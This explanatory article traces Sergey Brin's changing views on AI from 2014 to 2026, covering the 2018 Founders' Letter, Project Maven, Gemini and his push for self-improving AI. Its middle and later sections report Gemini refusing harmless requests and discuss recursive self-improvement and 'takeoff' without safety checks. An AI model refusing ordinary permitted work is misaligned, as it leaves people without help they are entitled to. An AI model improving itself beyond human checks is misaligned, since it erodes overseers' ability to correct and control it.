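# Sergey Brin's views on AI, from the 2018 Founders' Letter to the race for AGI

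## What Brin said about AI before leaving daily work in 2019

Sergey Brin is a Russian-born American computer scientist who founded Google in 1998 with Larry Page, whom he met when both were graduate students at Stanford University. He later ran Google X, the company's lab for long-shot projects such as self-driving cars, and was president of Alphabet, Google's parent company, from 2015 to 2019. He stepped down in December 2019 and returned a few years later to work on AI. In a 2018 letter to shareholders, he asked whether AI was safe, and in 2025 he told Google's AI staff that the final race to artificial general intelligence was on. He left a fair record of his early views, which helps show how much they changed.

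Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the 2020s Brin often uses the term for AI that can improve itself, but before 2019 he used "general intelligence" in the ordinary sense. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. It has many simple units joined by numerical connections. During training, the program takes in an example, such as a photograph, compares its answer with the right one, and adjusts each connection slightly so that its next answer is closer. After enough rounds, it can label photographs that were not among its examples. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Google's deep learning group, Google Brain, began inside Google X while Brin ran it. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, aimed to build general intelligence. It merged with Google Brain in 2023.

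### The 2014 talk and Davos 2017

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla interviewed Brin and Page together in a video posted to YouTube in early July 2014 (Lorenzetti, 2014, *Google's Larry Page*). When Khosla asked how far machine learning had come, Brin described two efforts, according to the Khosla Ventures transcript. Google Brain processed input such as vision and already helped the self-driving cars and a number of Google services. DeepMind was working on something more general, which Google hoped would "in theory" become fully reasoning AI one day. Brin said computer scientists had promised such AI for decades without delivering, so it would be "foolish" to make forecasts about it.

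Brin added that human beings are proof that intelligent things can exist, so the audience should presume that machines would someday "reason, think and do things better than we can".

The two halves of that answer are compatible. An existence proof shows that something is possible but not when it will happen, so Brin could hold the second half firmly while refusing to name a year. However, human brains prove only that human-level intelligence is possible, and Brin gave no reason to think that "better" is possible too.

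He had held something like this position for years. The Japan Times (2016) describes an interview, which it dates to 2004, in which Brin compared the ultimate search engine to HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, without the "bug" that led HAL to kill the crew. In Google's *2008 Founders' Letter*, Brin told shareholders that perfect search would need human-level AI, which many at the company thought was "still quite distant". He also made a forecast that proved fairly accurate, that within a decade people would stop thinking of image processing, speech recognition and language processing as AI and treat them as standard things computers do. He credited the progress to huge data sets and cheap computing, and did not mention neural networks.

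Brin was calmer than Page about jobs in 2014. Khosla suggested that machines might replace more than half of current jobs and called the prospect "a little bit scary". Page guessed that less than 1% of the work being done at the time was needed to meet people's basic needs, and he proposed a shorter working week. Brin said he would "quibble", and that in the near term the need for labour would shift from place to place because people always want more of something.

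In January 2017, Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, interviewed Brin at its meeting in Davos. Brin opened by telling the audience to doubt his answers. In remarks printed in the World Economic Forum's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin*, he said that anyone who had trained as a computer scientist in the 1990s "knew that AI didn't work", because people had tried neural nets and got nowhere. So when Google Brain started up under him, he ignored it. According to Kuo's *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin*, Jeff Dean, one of the group's lead researchers, told Brin in 2011 that the computer had made a picture of a cat, and Brin brushed him off.

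The cat picture deserved more attention than it got. Google Brain's researchers had trained a large network on still frames from YouTube videos, and one unit had come to respond to cats' faces. The picture showed what that unit responded to most strongly. The network had learned to detect cats without labels, which Brin's training had taught him not to expect.

Six years later, Brin said, Google Brain touched every one of the company's main projects, from search to photos to ads. He said the AI revolution "definitely surprised me, even though I was sitting right there". He thought nobody knew the limits of these systems and that it was "impossible to forecast accurately" what they would do. He felt like "the Luddite in the room" amid the excitement at Davos.

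His inattention may stem partly from how he ran Google X. In the 2014 talk, he described a rule of "atoms not bits", which required every project to have a physical component, and said he had moved out a few projects that were closer to Google's core. He didn't name them, but Google Brain fits the description because it was all software and left Google X.

Brin declined to forecast AI's progress in both 2014 and 2017, but for different reasons. In 2014 it was because the field had promised too much, and by 2017 it was because he himself had expected too little. Experience of errors in both directions is a decent reason to distrust predicted dates, and neither error undermines the presumption that machines will eventually overtake people. The progress must have surprised him well before Davos, since he was already listing Google Brain's uses in 2014. In the transcript and the Forum's accounts,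 he raised no danger from the machines themselves on either occasion.

### The 2018 Founders' Letter

In late April 2018, Brin raised the question of AI's dangers in Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter*, the annual letter to shareholders, which he wrote that year. He opened with Dickens's line about the best of times and the worst of times, then turned to hardware. The Pentium II chips that Google used in its first year did about 100 million arithmetic operations a second. The graphics chips of 2018 did about 20 trillion, 200,000 times as many, and Google's own AI processors could do 180 trillion, or 1.8 million times as many. Brin attributed this growth to the steady improvement of chips, demand from gaming and cryptocurrency, and, most important, machine learning, which needed faster processors and gave companies a reason to build them.

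Brin wrote in the letter that the new spring in AI was "the most significant development in computing in my lifetime". He recalled that neural networks had been "a forgotten footnote" when Google began, and listed eleven things the company now did with them. They included recognising objects for self-driving cars, translating over 100 languages, captioning a billion videos, helping doctors diagnose eye disease caused by diabetes, and discovering planets. The last item was AutoML, software that designs better neural networks, which Brin mentioned in one line without expressing hope or fear about it. AutoML is an early and limited case of what people now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

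After the list, Brin raised five short questions about these tools. He asked how they would affect employment, how people could understand what they were doing "under the hood," how they might manipulate people, and whether they were fair and safe. He did not answer the questions, but wrote that serious research was going into all five. He said safety alone covered a wide range of concerns, "from the fears of sci-fi style sentience" to near-term matters such as checking how well self-driving cars perform.

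As evidence of that research he named four Alphabet efforts, which Pulse Nigeria's *Sergey Brin*, a reprint of Business Insider's coverage, lists in full:

- *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*
- DeepMind Ethics & Society
- PAIR, the People+AI Research Initiative
- the Partnership on AI

In the first, a blog post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. He argued that talk of AI risk had been too speculative and needed grounding in machine learning research. DeepMind Ethics & Society studied the social effects of AI, PAIR worked on how people use AI systems, and the Partnership on AI brought rival companies and outside groups together to discuss good practice. The list was respectable for 2018, though none of the four had the power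 to stop a product.

Brin ended the 2018 Founders' Letter by writing that technology companies had historically been idealistic about their inventions, and he thought history had mostly justified this. But he acknowledged that people around the world were raising legitimate questions, and wrote that the way ahead called for "deep responsibility, care, and humility".

Brin's omissions matter as much as what he said for judging how his views later changed. He proposed no slowdown and no limit on what Alphabet would build, and he did not promise to hold back if the safety concerns proved justified. He gave no date for AGI and did not use the term. He expected machine learning to keep moving fast and Alphabet to remain a leader "in both the technological and ethical evolution of the field".

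Much of the press presented Brin's letter as a warning. The Independent's *Google founder warns of AI's 'sci-fi style sentience' potential* opened by reporting that AI's evolution could lead to the doomsday scenarios of science fiction. Brin had described sentience as a fear that people have, at the far end of a range of worries that researchers were looking into, but he had not said that AI could lead to doomsday. The Register's *Google founder Sergey Brin promises to protect humanity from AI* based its joke on a promise he had not made. 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin in Alphabet Founders' Letter notes AI 'technology renaissance'* (2018) stayed closer to the text, putting the renaissance before the caution.

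The coverage was more convincing about the letter's tone. *Alphabet's Brin Stresses Humility in Midst of Big Tech Backlash* (Bergen, 2018) called it "decidedly somber" for a usually quirky genre, and Pulse Nigeria described a marked change in Brin. His previous letter supports this. Alphabet's *2014 Founders' Letter* mentions machine learning once, as something that helps Google Photos, and the nearest thing to a safety discussion is a remark that self-driving cars are "a risk worth taking" because over a million people a year die on the roads. Three years later, he was asking whether the whole technology was safe. But any Alphabet president would probably have struck a humble note that spring, because Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal had just broken, a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian in March, and regulators on two continents were looking hard at Google.

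### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to help analysts deal with the large volume of video from military drones. Like other neural networks, the software was trained to classify unfamiliar objects by their resemblance to familiar ones (C4ISRNET, 2018). Google said that it only flagged images for human review and served non-offensive uses. After Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to Brin and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 13 March. The campaign argued that identifying objects could quickly blur into identifying targets, and asked Google to commit to staying out of autonomous weapons. By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", according to Shane and Wakabayashi (2018),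 in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*.

Brin published his letter about three weeks after that and did not mention Maven. Bergen noticed the omission at once, and Spasojevic, in *Sergey Brin Talks About The Threats From AI*, repeated The Verge's complaint that Brin had left out military uses altogether. A shareholder letter is an awkward place to argue about a live contract, and a Google spokesperson had publicly acknowledged the work in March, but Brin did write about Ethereum, quantum computing and a property development in Toronto. His question "Are they safe?" seems odd given his silence on the drone footage that Google was then helping to interpret.

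Brin defended Google's work on Maven in private. In late May, according to a New York Times account relayed by Fortune (2018), he told employees that the world would be better off if militaries dealt with Google as well as with traditional defence contractors. Google had also pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft were already in the running. Fortune's columnist called Brin's argument a rationalization "that could justify almost any unethical or risky decision". The objection is partly fair, because anyone who thinks well of their own intentions can make the same case for entering any field. Brin's claim could still be true of Maven, but he would have had to show how Google's involvement made the drone programme more careful, and he did not try to do so in the reported remark.

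The protest worked for a while. On 1 June Google told staff it would not renew the Maven contract after March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that nearly a dozen employees had resigned, and that executives had played down Maven as a $9 million deal while expecting it to grow to $250 million a year. A week later Google issued AI principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance work. Kelleher (2018) treated them with some suspicion in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025. Nolan (2026) found in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that staff had little leverage over a new Pentagon contract.

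### The 2019 departure

On 3 December 2019, Brin and Page announced that they were stepping down immediately as president and chief executive of Alphabet. In *A letter from Larry and Sergey*, they gave a managerial reason: Alphabet was well established, its companies ran well on their own, and it no longer needed "two CEOs and a President". They compared Google, then 21, to a child ready to leave home, and said they would act as proud parents, offering "advice and love, but not daily nagging". Pichai would run both Google and Alphabet.

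When they explained why they were leaving daily work, neither founder suggested that AI was a reason to stay or to go. They mentioned machine learning twice, once alongside energy efficiency and transportation as a field where Google was being creative, and once alongside cloud computing as a technology its products relied on. They did not return to the safety questions of 2018.

The announcement surprised few people who followed the company. Alphabet said the changes had long been discussed, according to *Google co-founders step aside as Pichai takes helm of parent Alphabet* (Dave, 2019), and Brin had been spending his time on robotics, health ventures and other research. Both founders had already stopped attending the weekly question sessions with employees. In *With Larry Page and Sergey Brin Gone, Alphabet's Problems Are Sundar Pichai's*, Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) treated the news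 as unremarkable, saying Brin had followed "eccentric pursuits" for years. People leave jobs for many reasons, and Brin later regretted leaving this one (Fortune, 2025). But he probably didn't think AGI was a few years off, since he chose to step back from one of the companies most likely to build it.

Alphabet (2019) confirmed that Brin and Page would stay on the board, and they planned to keep talking regularly with Pichai about subjects they cared about. *Google co-founders step down as executives from parent company, Alphabet* (Lerman, 2019) cited an April 2019 filing in which Brin held 41.3% of the company's Class B shares, which carry extra votes, and 25.2% of the total vote. Page had 26.1% and Pichai less than 1%, so Brin and Page together could still outvote all other shareholders combined.

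## The return to Google and the work on Gemini, 2022 to 2024

For about three years after stepping down, Brin kept his board seat and his votes but had little to do with Google's daily business. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next words. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design ChatGPT uses, five years earlier, but the company had not publicly released anything comparable.

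Within three weeks Google had reportedly declared a "code red" and told teams to pause other projects and work on AI, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google's 'code red' moment as ChatGPT shook the company*. Pichai later denied declaring one, as Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI* notes. The evidence that the founders came back to help is stronger. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Pichai had called in Page and Brin, and that they had met executives to discuss AI strategy (relayed in Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*). Bloomberg's sources, cited by The Decoder, also described the founders as more involved, and Pichai has since recalled Brin taking part again.

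Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February 2023. In April it merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind. Hassabis later explained that even Google lacked the computing power to run two frontier projects at once (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Gemini became the new lab's main project.

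By July the Wall Street Journal reported that Brin came to the Mountain View offices three to four days a week and worked alongside the researchers building Gemini. The Journal's sources said he had joined AI meetings in late 2022 and had become steadily more involved since, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google*. He seems to have returned gradually over about half a year, although Brin links his return to the reopening of Google's offices after the pandemic.

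### Brin's part in the first Gemini models

ChannelNews' *Co-Founder Sergey Brin Helps Google Get A Wriggle-On With AI* relayed the Journal's report that Brin held weekly discussions of AI research with employees, and Android Authority's *Google co-founder comes back to company to bolster its AI efforts* (2023) relayed its report that he helped with hiring. The Journal's sources for both claims were unnamed, but the claims are specific and unsurprising, since a founder is useful for recruiting scarce researchers.

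The firmest record of Brin's work on Gemini is the author list of the technical report *Gemini*, which Google published on 6 December 2023. The report introduced Gemini 1.0, a family of models in three sizes trained on text, images, audio and video together. The largest, Ultra, beat earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 90.04%, just above the 89.8% that the exam's creators estimated for human experts. To get that score, Google had the model work through each question many times and took the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed.

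In *Gemini*, Google listed Brin as a "Core Contributor", defined as someone with "significant impact throughout the project". About 400 others had the same credit, in random order. Above them were 36 leads and co-leads of sub-teams, two overall technical leads (Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals) and two program leads (Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu). Brin held none of these roles. Business Insider's *Google confirms that its cofounder Sergey Brin played a key role* (2023) somewhat overstated the significance of the credit. It shows that Google counted him as a substantial member of the team, but not what he did, and leaving out a co-founder would have been awkward.

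The evidence that he wrote code is mixed. Hummel, writing for Leaders.com, relayed a report that Brin had filed some AI code on his return. Hassabis told Fortune in 2026 that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming", but he was describing recent work, not specifically the first models. Brin was more modest when asked in March 2024. In a machine-made transcript by Thompson (2024), in *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)*, he replies that he was "not actually writing code". In the tidied version in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*, he says he had not done so recently. Fortune's reporter heard the same answer as a yes. By all three accounts, any code he did write would not impress anyone, and in both transcripts he describes occasional debugging and small experiments to see how a model worked. He also had AI write code for him because he was "rusty".

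At the All-In Summit in September 2024, an interviewer repeated a popular but unconfirmed story about Brin. He had heard that engineers once showed Brin that their AI could write code, but were holding that ability back from Gemini in case it made mistakes, and that Brin told them to release it. Brin replied that he didn't remember the specifics but was "not surprised".

He did all this without an executive title. CTech's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini* carried an August 2026 Reuters report that he still held no executive position but had informal influence over AI development. This makes it hard to assign him responsibility for particular decisions, because a request from him could matter a great deal at Google whether or not the decision was his.

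### The August 2023 hackathon

On 12 August 2023 Brin turned up at a hackathon at AGI House, a mansion in Hillsborough, California, where AI founders live and work together. He took the microphone to fill time until the musician Grimes arrived. He did not introduce himself, and many of the roughly 200 guests did not recognise him at first. Heath reported the session in *Why Google's co-founder left retirement to work on AI*, using an attendee's recording.

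Brin's answers were short and mostly jokes. When someone asked how people would get value from their lives if AI did all the work, he said, "I don't need the income. Actually, I don't get paid." He then took questions alongside Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher, and the discussion turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Karpathy argued that a system that learns from human examples cannot surpass the best human, so going further would require systems that learn on their own by trial and error. Brin seemed to agree, but added only that the world had this kind of training but not AGI, "except for whatever is in Andrej's closet". Heath quotes nothing from him about safety.

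### The faulty images and the March 2024 session

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to the Gemini app. Users soon found that it depicted Nazis, popes and medieval Vikings as racially diverse. Google stopped it from generating people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the errors. Google had tuned the feature so that a request for football players, for example, would show people of various ethnicities, but it had not allowed for requests where showing a range of ethnicities was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Alphabet's shares lost about $90 billion in value, and Pichai told staff that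 the results were "completely unacceptable", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*.

Brin returned to AGI House on 2 March to show developers a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the first question was about the images. He said Google had "definitely messed up", mostly through a lack of thorough testing, and that people were upset "for good reasons". This fits Raghavan's explanation, since the tuning caused the fault and better testing would have caught it. Brin also said that Gemini's text models leaned left in many cases, and that Google had not intended this and did not fully understand why. He said the latest version was "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered, which is weak evidence of how it would perform on others.

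A moment later he told the developers that the model they were about to try "hasn't been thoroughly tested that way" either, though he didn't expect it to have strong leanings. 1.5 Pro was not in the public app, and letting developers try a model is one way to find its faults, but he had just blamed inadequate testing for an expensive failure.

Brin admitted that nobody at Google had expected the new model to be so capable. It had been part of a "scaling ladder", a series of training runs at increasing sizes that shows researchers what to expect from larger ones. When Google saw what it could do, he said, "we don't want to wait". He was especially impressed by its ability to read a million tokens (fragments of words) at once. People had given it an app's code and a video of the app malfunctioning, and it had found the bug, though Brin said he didn't really understand how.

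Late in the session, someone asked Brin whether he wanted to build AGI. He said yes, adding that people meant different things by the term and that for him "the reasoning aspects" were the exciting part. This focus on reasoning is close to the ordinary sense of AGI.

Another questioner asked what very long inputs might mean for AI that rewrites its own instructions, for its autonomy, and for AGI. Brin said it was "very exciting to have these things actually improve themselves". He recalled a game he had written as a graduate student in which the player shot at walls that stood for bits of the computer's memory, flipping them until the machine crashed. He thought AI might already be able to keep improving itself without human guidance in some very limited domains, but not in serious work, partly because large programs did not fit into even a million tokens. He said he would use Gemini on its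 own code with a person helping. He was now openly enthusiastic about self-improvement, whereas in 2018 he had listed AutoML without comment, but he still thought unguided self-improvement in serious work was some way off.

### The All-In Summit, September 2024

Brin's next substantial appearance was at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast, where he said he was at Google "pretty much every day". *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Is Back at the Company* (Shibu, 2024) described this as Brin's first public confirmation that he was back. The full transcript is titled *In conversation with Sergey Brin*.

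Brin mainly argued that Google had been "too timid to deploy" language models. He accepted that it had good reasons for caution, since the models made stupid mistakes and said embarrassing things, and a company of Google's size had more to lose. But the models also let people do things they could never have done before, and he said Google needed "to be willing to have some embarrassments, and take some risks". He thought it should release the models and let people find new uses for them, rather than keep them hidden until they were perfect, as long as it told people plainly that the models would sometimes get things badly wrong.

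Brin's argument is good for the failures he had in mind. If a chatbot botches a Sudoku or draws a ridiculous Viking, the user can usually see the mistake and Google can fix it, so waiting for perfection does more harm than good. The argument is much weaker for errors that users cannot spot, or for harm to people who never chose to use the product. Brin knew about such cases, since he had raised the safety of self-driving cars in 2018, but at the summit he did not say which kinds of failure should delay a release.

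He was cautious on other subjects. He doubted that companies should extrapolate their spending on computing a thousandfold, because better algorithms might be contributing more than extra hardware. He expected separate systems to merge into "a more unified model", but wouldn't use his interviewer's term, "god model". He found it really hard to think five years ahead. When the interviewer suggested that AI was not really a race between companies, Brin called competition "very helpful" and mentioned, with some pride, that Google had recently led a public chatbot ranking for a couple of weeks. He gave no date for AGI in the interview or at either AGI House event.

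### The 2018 questions in 2023 and 2024

Brin's five questions in the 2018 letter were about jobs, understanding, manipulation, fairness and safety. The first four came up in the three appearances, mostly because someone in the audience raised them.

In March 2024, Brin was asked about a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that programming was finished as a career. He wouldn't single out programming, since AI seemed to help in many careers, from customer support to medicine, and he told developers who wanted career advice to try a fortune teller. Asked whether models would remain black boxes, he was fairly optimistic. He said that researchers could learn how models worked, for example by looking at which parts of the input each layer of the network attends to, but that this took a huge amount of time and most of the effort went into finding out why models failed. He came closest to discussing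 fairness in his remarks on political leanings.

His most serious answer was about false information, which overlaps with his 2018 question about manipulation. He called models' fabricated answers a "big problem" and hoped for a breakthrough that would bring them close to zero, though he said Google could not count on one. He thought detecting AI-generated content was important because anyone could adjust an openly available model to produce misinformation. He said AI was not ready to answer any medical question a patient might ask. He was more hopeful about computer security, where he guessed that AI would help overall because insecure code often comes from laziness.

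Brin said nothing about people losing control of AI, or about AI causing large-scale harm, in either Thompson's transcript of the March session or the All-In transcript. He also didn't mention Google's work on such risks, which included a safety sub-team for the first Gemini models, led by Jilin Chen, and tests by outside groups of Ultra's hacking abilities and its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

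His silence is weak evidence about what he privately thought. These were informal sessions with excited audiences, and a shareholder letter is a more natural place for worries. He also hadn't answered any of the five questions in 2018. But when he was asked in March about self-improvement and autonomy, he had an obvious opening to mention the dangers, and he talked instead about how exciting it was and why it didn't work yet.

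## The 2025 memo, AGI before 2030 and the push for self-improving AI

On 26 February 2025, Brin sent a memo to the Google DeepMind staff working on Gemini. The New York Times first reported the memo, and The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'* printed the full text. Brin praised two years of work, then wrote that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He thought Google had all the ingredients to win if it worked much harder.

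Brin never explained why this race would be the final one, but the first of his nine points suggests a reason. "AGI will happen with takeoff," he wrote, "when the AI improves itself." Takeoff is the period of fast progress that many researchers expect once AI can do the work of building better AI. If one lab reached takeoff first and its lead kept growing, its rivals might never catch up. Eleven months earlier, Brin had told developers that AI was not ready to improve itself unaided in serious work, but he was now asking Google to organise its work around making that possible.

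### From coding skill to AGI

Brin's first point began "Code matters most". The argument is roughly that an AI model is software, and researchers improve it largely by writing more software, such as programs that prepare the training data, try out new designs and measure the results. A model that codes well can take over some of that work. The next model should then be better, partly because the last one helped build it, and it can take over more. Brin expected this to start "with a lot of human help".

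He added that Gemini had to perform well on Google's "1p code" (first-party code), the company's own private software, which includes the programs that train Gemini. A model that does well on public programming tests but poorly on Google's internal code would be little help in building its successor.

The weak point in the argument is the step from faster coding to faster AI progress. If coding takes 40% of the time needed to produce a better model, and AI cuts that to zero, the whole job still takes 60% as long as before, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would also have to choose and interpret the experiments, or the experiments would have to run faster. Even then, progress might not keep accelerating, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

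Some of Brin's other points would help with this, whether or not he had it in mind. He wanted researchers to test many ideas in small experiments and scale up only those whose advantage grew. He warned that working too much at large scale leads to minor tweaks and to models tuned to do well on particular tests. He also complained about waiting 20 minutes to run a bit of Python on Borg, the system that runs jobs in Google's data centres. Finally, he wanted simple methods, and ideally "one recipe and one model" that people could prompt for different uses instead of training a separate model for each.

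Two of his later remarks also support the argument, though he did not connect them to it. In May 2025 he guessed that better algorithms would matter even more than extra computing power, as he said they had in simulations of how bodies move under gravity. If he is right, an AI that writes better algorithms could speed up AI progress a lot without waiting for new data centres. In 2026, in a talk transcribed by CEOInterviews.AI, he said that training a model to code can also improve its mathematical reasoning, and vice versa. Training a model to code could therefore make it more general even if it never helped to build another model.

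### Sixty hours a week and "nanny products"

Brin drew his advice on working hours from his own experience and gave no figures on hours and output. He called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" and said people who worked much more could burn out or lose creativity. He was harsher about a small number who did "the bare minimum to get by", whom he called unproductive and demoralising to everyone else.

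He also recommended being in the office at least every weekday, because he thought people communicated far better in person than by video, and he wanted those working on the same thing to sit together. The memo did not change Google's official policy of three days a week in the office, according to Fortune (2025). In two further points, he asked for clear lines of responsibility and for tools and tests that worked properly.

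In his last point, headed "No punting", he wrote that Google could not "keep building nanny products" because they were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds". A punt here is a refusal or an evasive answer. He wanted Google to build capable products and trust its users.

Brin had a reasonable argument, since Google had admitted a year earlier that Gemini was refusing harmless requests, and a model that will not answer ordinary questions is a worse product. But he did not say which filters he wanted removed. A filter might block a question about an election or instructions for making a nerve agent, and trusting users is a much better policy in the first case than in the second. The Verge took him to be pushing for the removal of Gemini's guardrails, which goes a little further than his words, though he did not rule it out.

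Brin does not mention safety in the memo. A note about productivity need not cover everything, and other people at Google DeepMind were working on safety. But Brin was telling researchers to aim for AI that improves itself, and he said nothing about checking whether each new model was safe before using it to build the next.

### "Before" 2030

Brin first said something similar in public on 20 May 2025 at Google's developer conference, I/O. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz was about to interview Hassabis on stage when Brin walked in and joined them. Kantrowitz asked Brin whether the race was why he had come back to Google. Brin said it wasn't, "although we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI", according to the transcript by The Singju Post. VentureBeat described this as Google quietly declaring war. Brin made the remark in passing and did not say how likely Google was to succeed.

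He was less sure that coming first would be decisive. He supposed that one company or country would reach AGI first, but said others might be close behind because AI companies were constantly leapfrogging one another. That fits awkwardly with a "final race" unless the leapfrogging stops once AI improves itself, but Brin said only that what would happen afterwards was very hard to foresee.

The 2030 date came from Kantrowitz, who asked in a quick-fire round at the end whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin replied that this put it "on that fine line", then said, "I'm going to say before." Hassabis chose "just after". Brin joked that he could ask for AGI but Hassabis had to deliver it.

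Brin's forecast was only a choice between two options that Kantrowitz had given him, and he offered no reasons, probability or definition of AGI. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reported his choice as just before 2030, and VentureBeat wrote that he answered "without hesitation". In the transcript, however, he grumbles about the date before answering and never says "just". His answer shows at most that he thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive within about four and a half years.

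Even that is a change for Brin, who said at Davos in 2017 that nobody could forecast AI accurately. But he hadn't dropped that view altogether. Moments before the 2030 question, Kantrowitz asked him what the web would look like in ten years, and Brin said he didn't think anyone really knew what the world would look like by then.

Earlier in the interview, Hassabis had explained what he meant by AGI (*Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, edited by Kantrowitz, 2025). He distinguished what a typical person can do from what the human brain can do "as an architecture", and reserved the term AGI for a system that could match the best that human brains have ever produced, naming Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. The system would also have to be consistent. He said anyone could find an obvious flaw in the chatbots of 2025 within minutes, whereas a team of experts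 should need a couple of months to find one in an AGI. He thought reaching AGI might take one or two more breakthroughs.

So Brin and Hassabis may not disagree much about dates. Hassabis set a higher bar and gave a slightly later date, as one would expect if the two men agreed about how fast AI was moving. He also spoke of a timescale of five to ten years, so "just after" 2030 was near the early end of his own range. A year later, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he still expected AGI around 2030 and now thought 2029 was possible.

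They differed more clearly in how they talked about self-improvement. A week before the interview, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that helps design better algorithms, including ones used to train language models. Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. "No, not an uncontrolled one," Hassabis replied. He said AI had improved itself in games such as chess and Go, where the rules are precise, but it was unclear whether this would work in the much messier real world. He also said the first AGI systems needed to be reliable and safe, while Brin did not raise safety in the interview.

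### The 2026 push on coding

In January 2026, Brin joined a panel at the Aspen Center for Physics. An earlier speaker had shown a graph on which AI led to either utopia or extinction. In the transcript on the page for *Short Preview of Sabrina debating AGI with Google founder Sergey Brin* (2026), which seems to mix up the speakers in places, Brin says that GDP per capita would go up in either case. The remark is a joke and doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is. He also said AI was so competitive that someone who spent a month crossing an ocean would be shocked by what they had missed.

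By then Google's main worry was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a "strike team" to improve Gemini's coding, after Brin and other leaders concluded that Claude was better at it. Keegan's *Google DeepMind builds "strike team" to catch up to Anthropic models* quotes a new memo in which Brin told staff that to win "the final sprint", Google had to urgently close the gap in "agentic execution", meaning carrying out long tasks with little supervision. He wanted the models to become Google's "primary developers".

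The team put the 2025 memo directly into practice. According to McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously led the main training stage for Google DeepMind's models, ran the team, with Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved. The team focused on long, complex tasks in which a model has to read many files and work out what the user wants. It also trained models on Google's private code. Google can't release those models, but it can use them to help build models it does release. According to Turing Post, the stated goal was "AI takeoff, or AI that can improve itself".

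Google did seem to be behind. The head of Anthropic's coding tool said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while Google's finance chief put Google's figure at about 50% in February. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the two companies may well count differently and Google has far more old software to maintain. But Google's leaders conceded that it was behind. On a July call with investors, Pichai named coding as an area to improve and said Google needed Gemini 4 to compete at the frontier (Southern, 2026, *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*). A few months after forming the strike team, Google reorganised it, made it a formal group and widened its work to tasks such as creating presentations, according to The Information.

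The clearest account of Brin's own part is a Reuters article, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). It reports that he told hundreds of employees at an April town hall that Google DeepMind must move faster, and that he used his influence as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement. The second claim comes from one anonymous source, and Google declined to answer questions about his involvement. The claim is plausible, since Brin had been arguing for self-improvement in writing for over a year, but we don't know how many people or chips he moved.

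On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis was stepping aside as head of Google DeepMind and that Kavukcuoglu would replace him. Hassabis became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, a post with less day-to-day management, according to Tech Brew. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical leads, left to found a company. One of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing, though none of them said Brin arranged the change. Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing the models for more than a year, so the change was less abrupt than it looked.

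### Two definitions of AGI

Brin finally said what he meant by AGI in a 2026 talk at AGI House, where he had also appeared in 2023 and 2024. Some web pages misdate the talk to June 2025. AGI House said it took place eleven days after Google I/O, and Brin discussed Gemini Omni, a model Google had introduced at the 2026 conference.

Brin was asked whether world models, AI systems that predict what will happen next in a physical setting, would help reach AGI. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It* quotes him as saying that he thinks of AGI as the idea that "the AI can actually improve itself". Other people, he said, take it to mean AI that can do anything a person can do, and "probably those people are more correct". AGI in that sense would have to understand and act in the physical world, so world models would be essential. He had spent less time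 on them because he was "deep into self-improvement".

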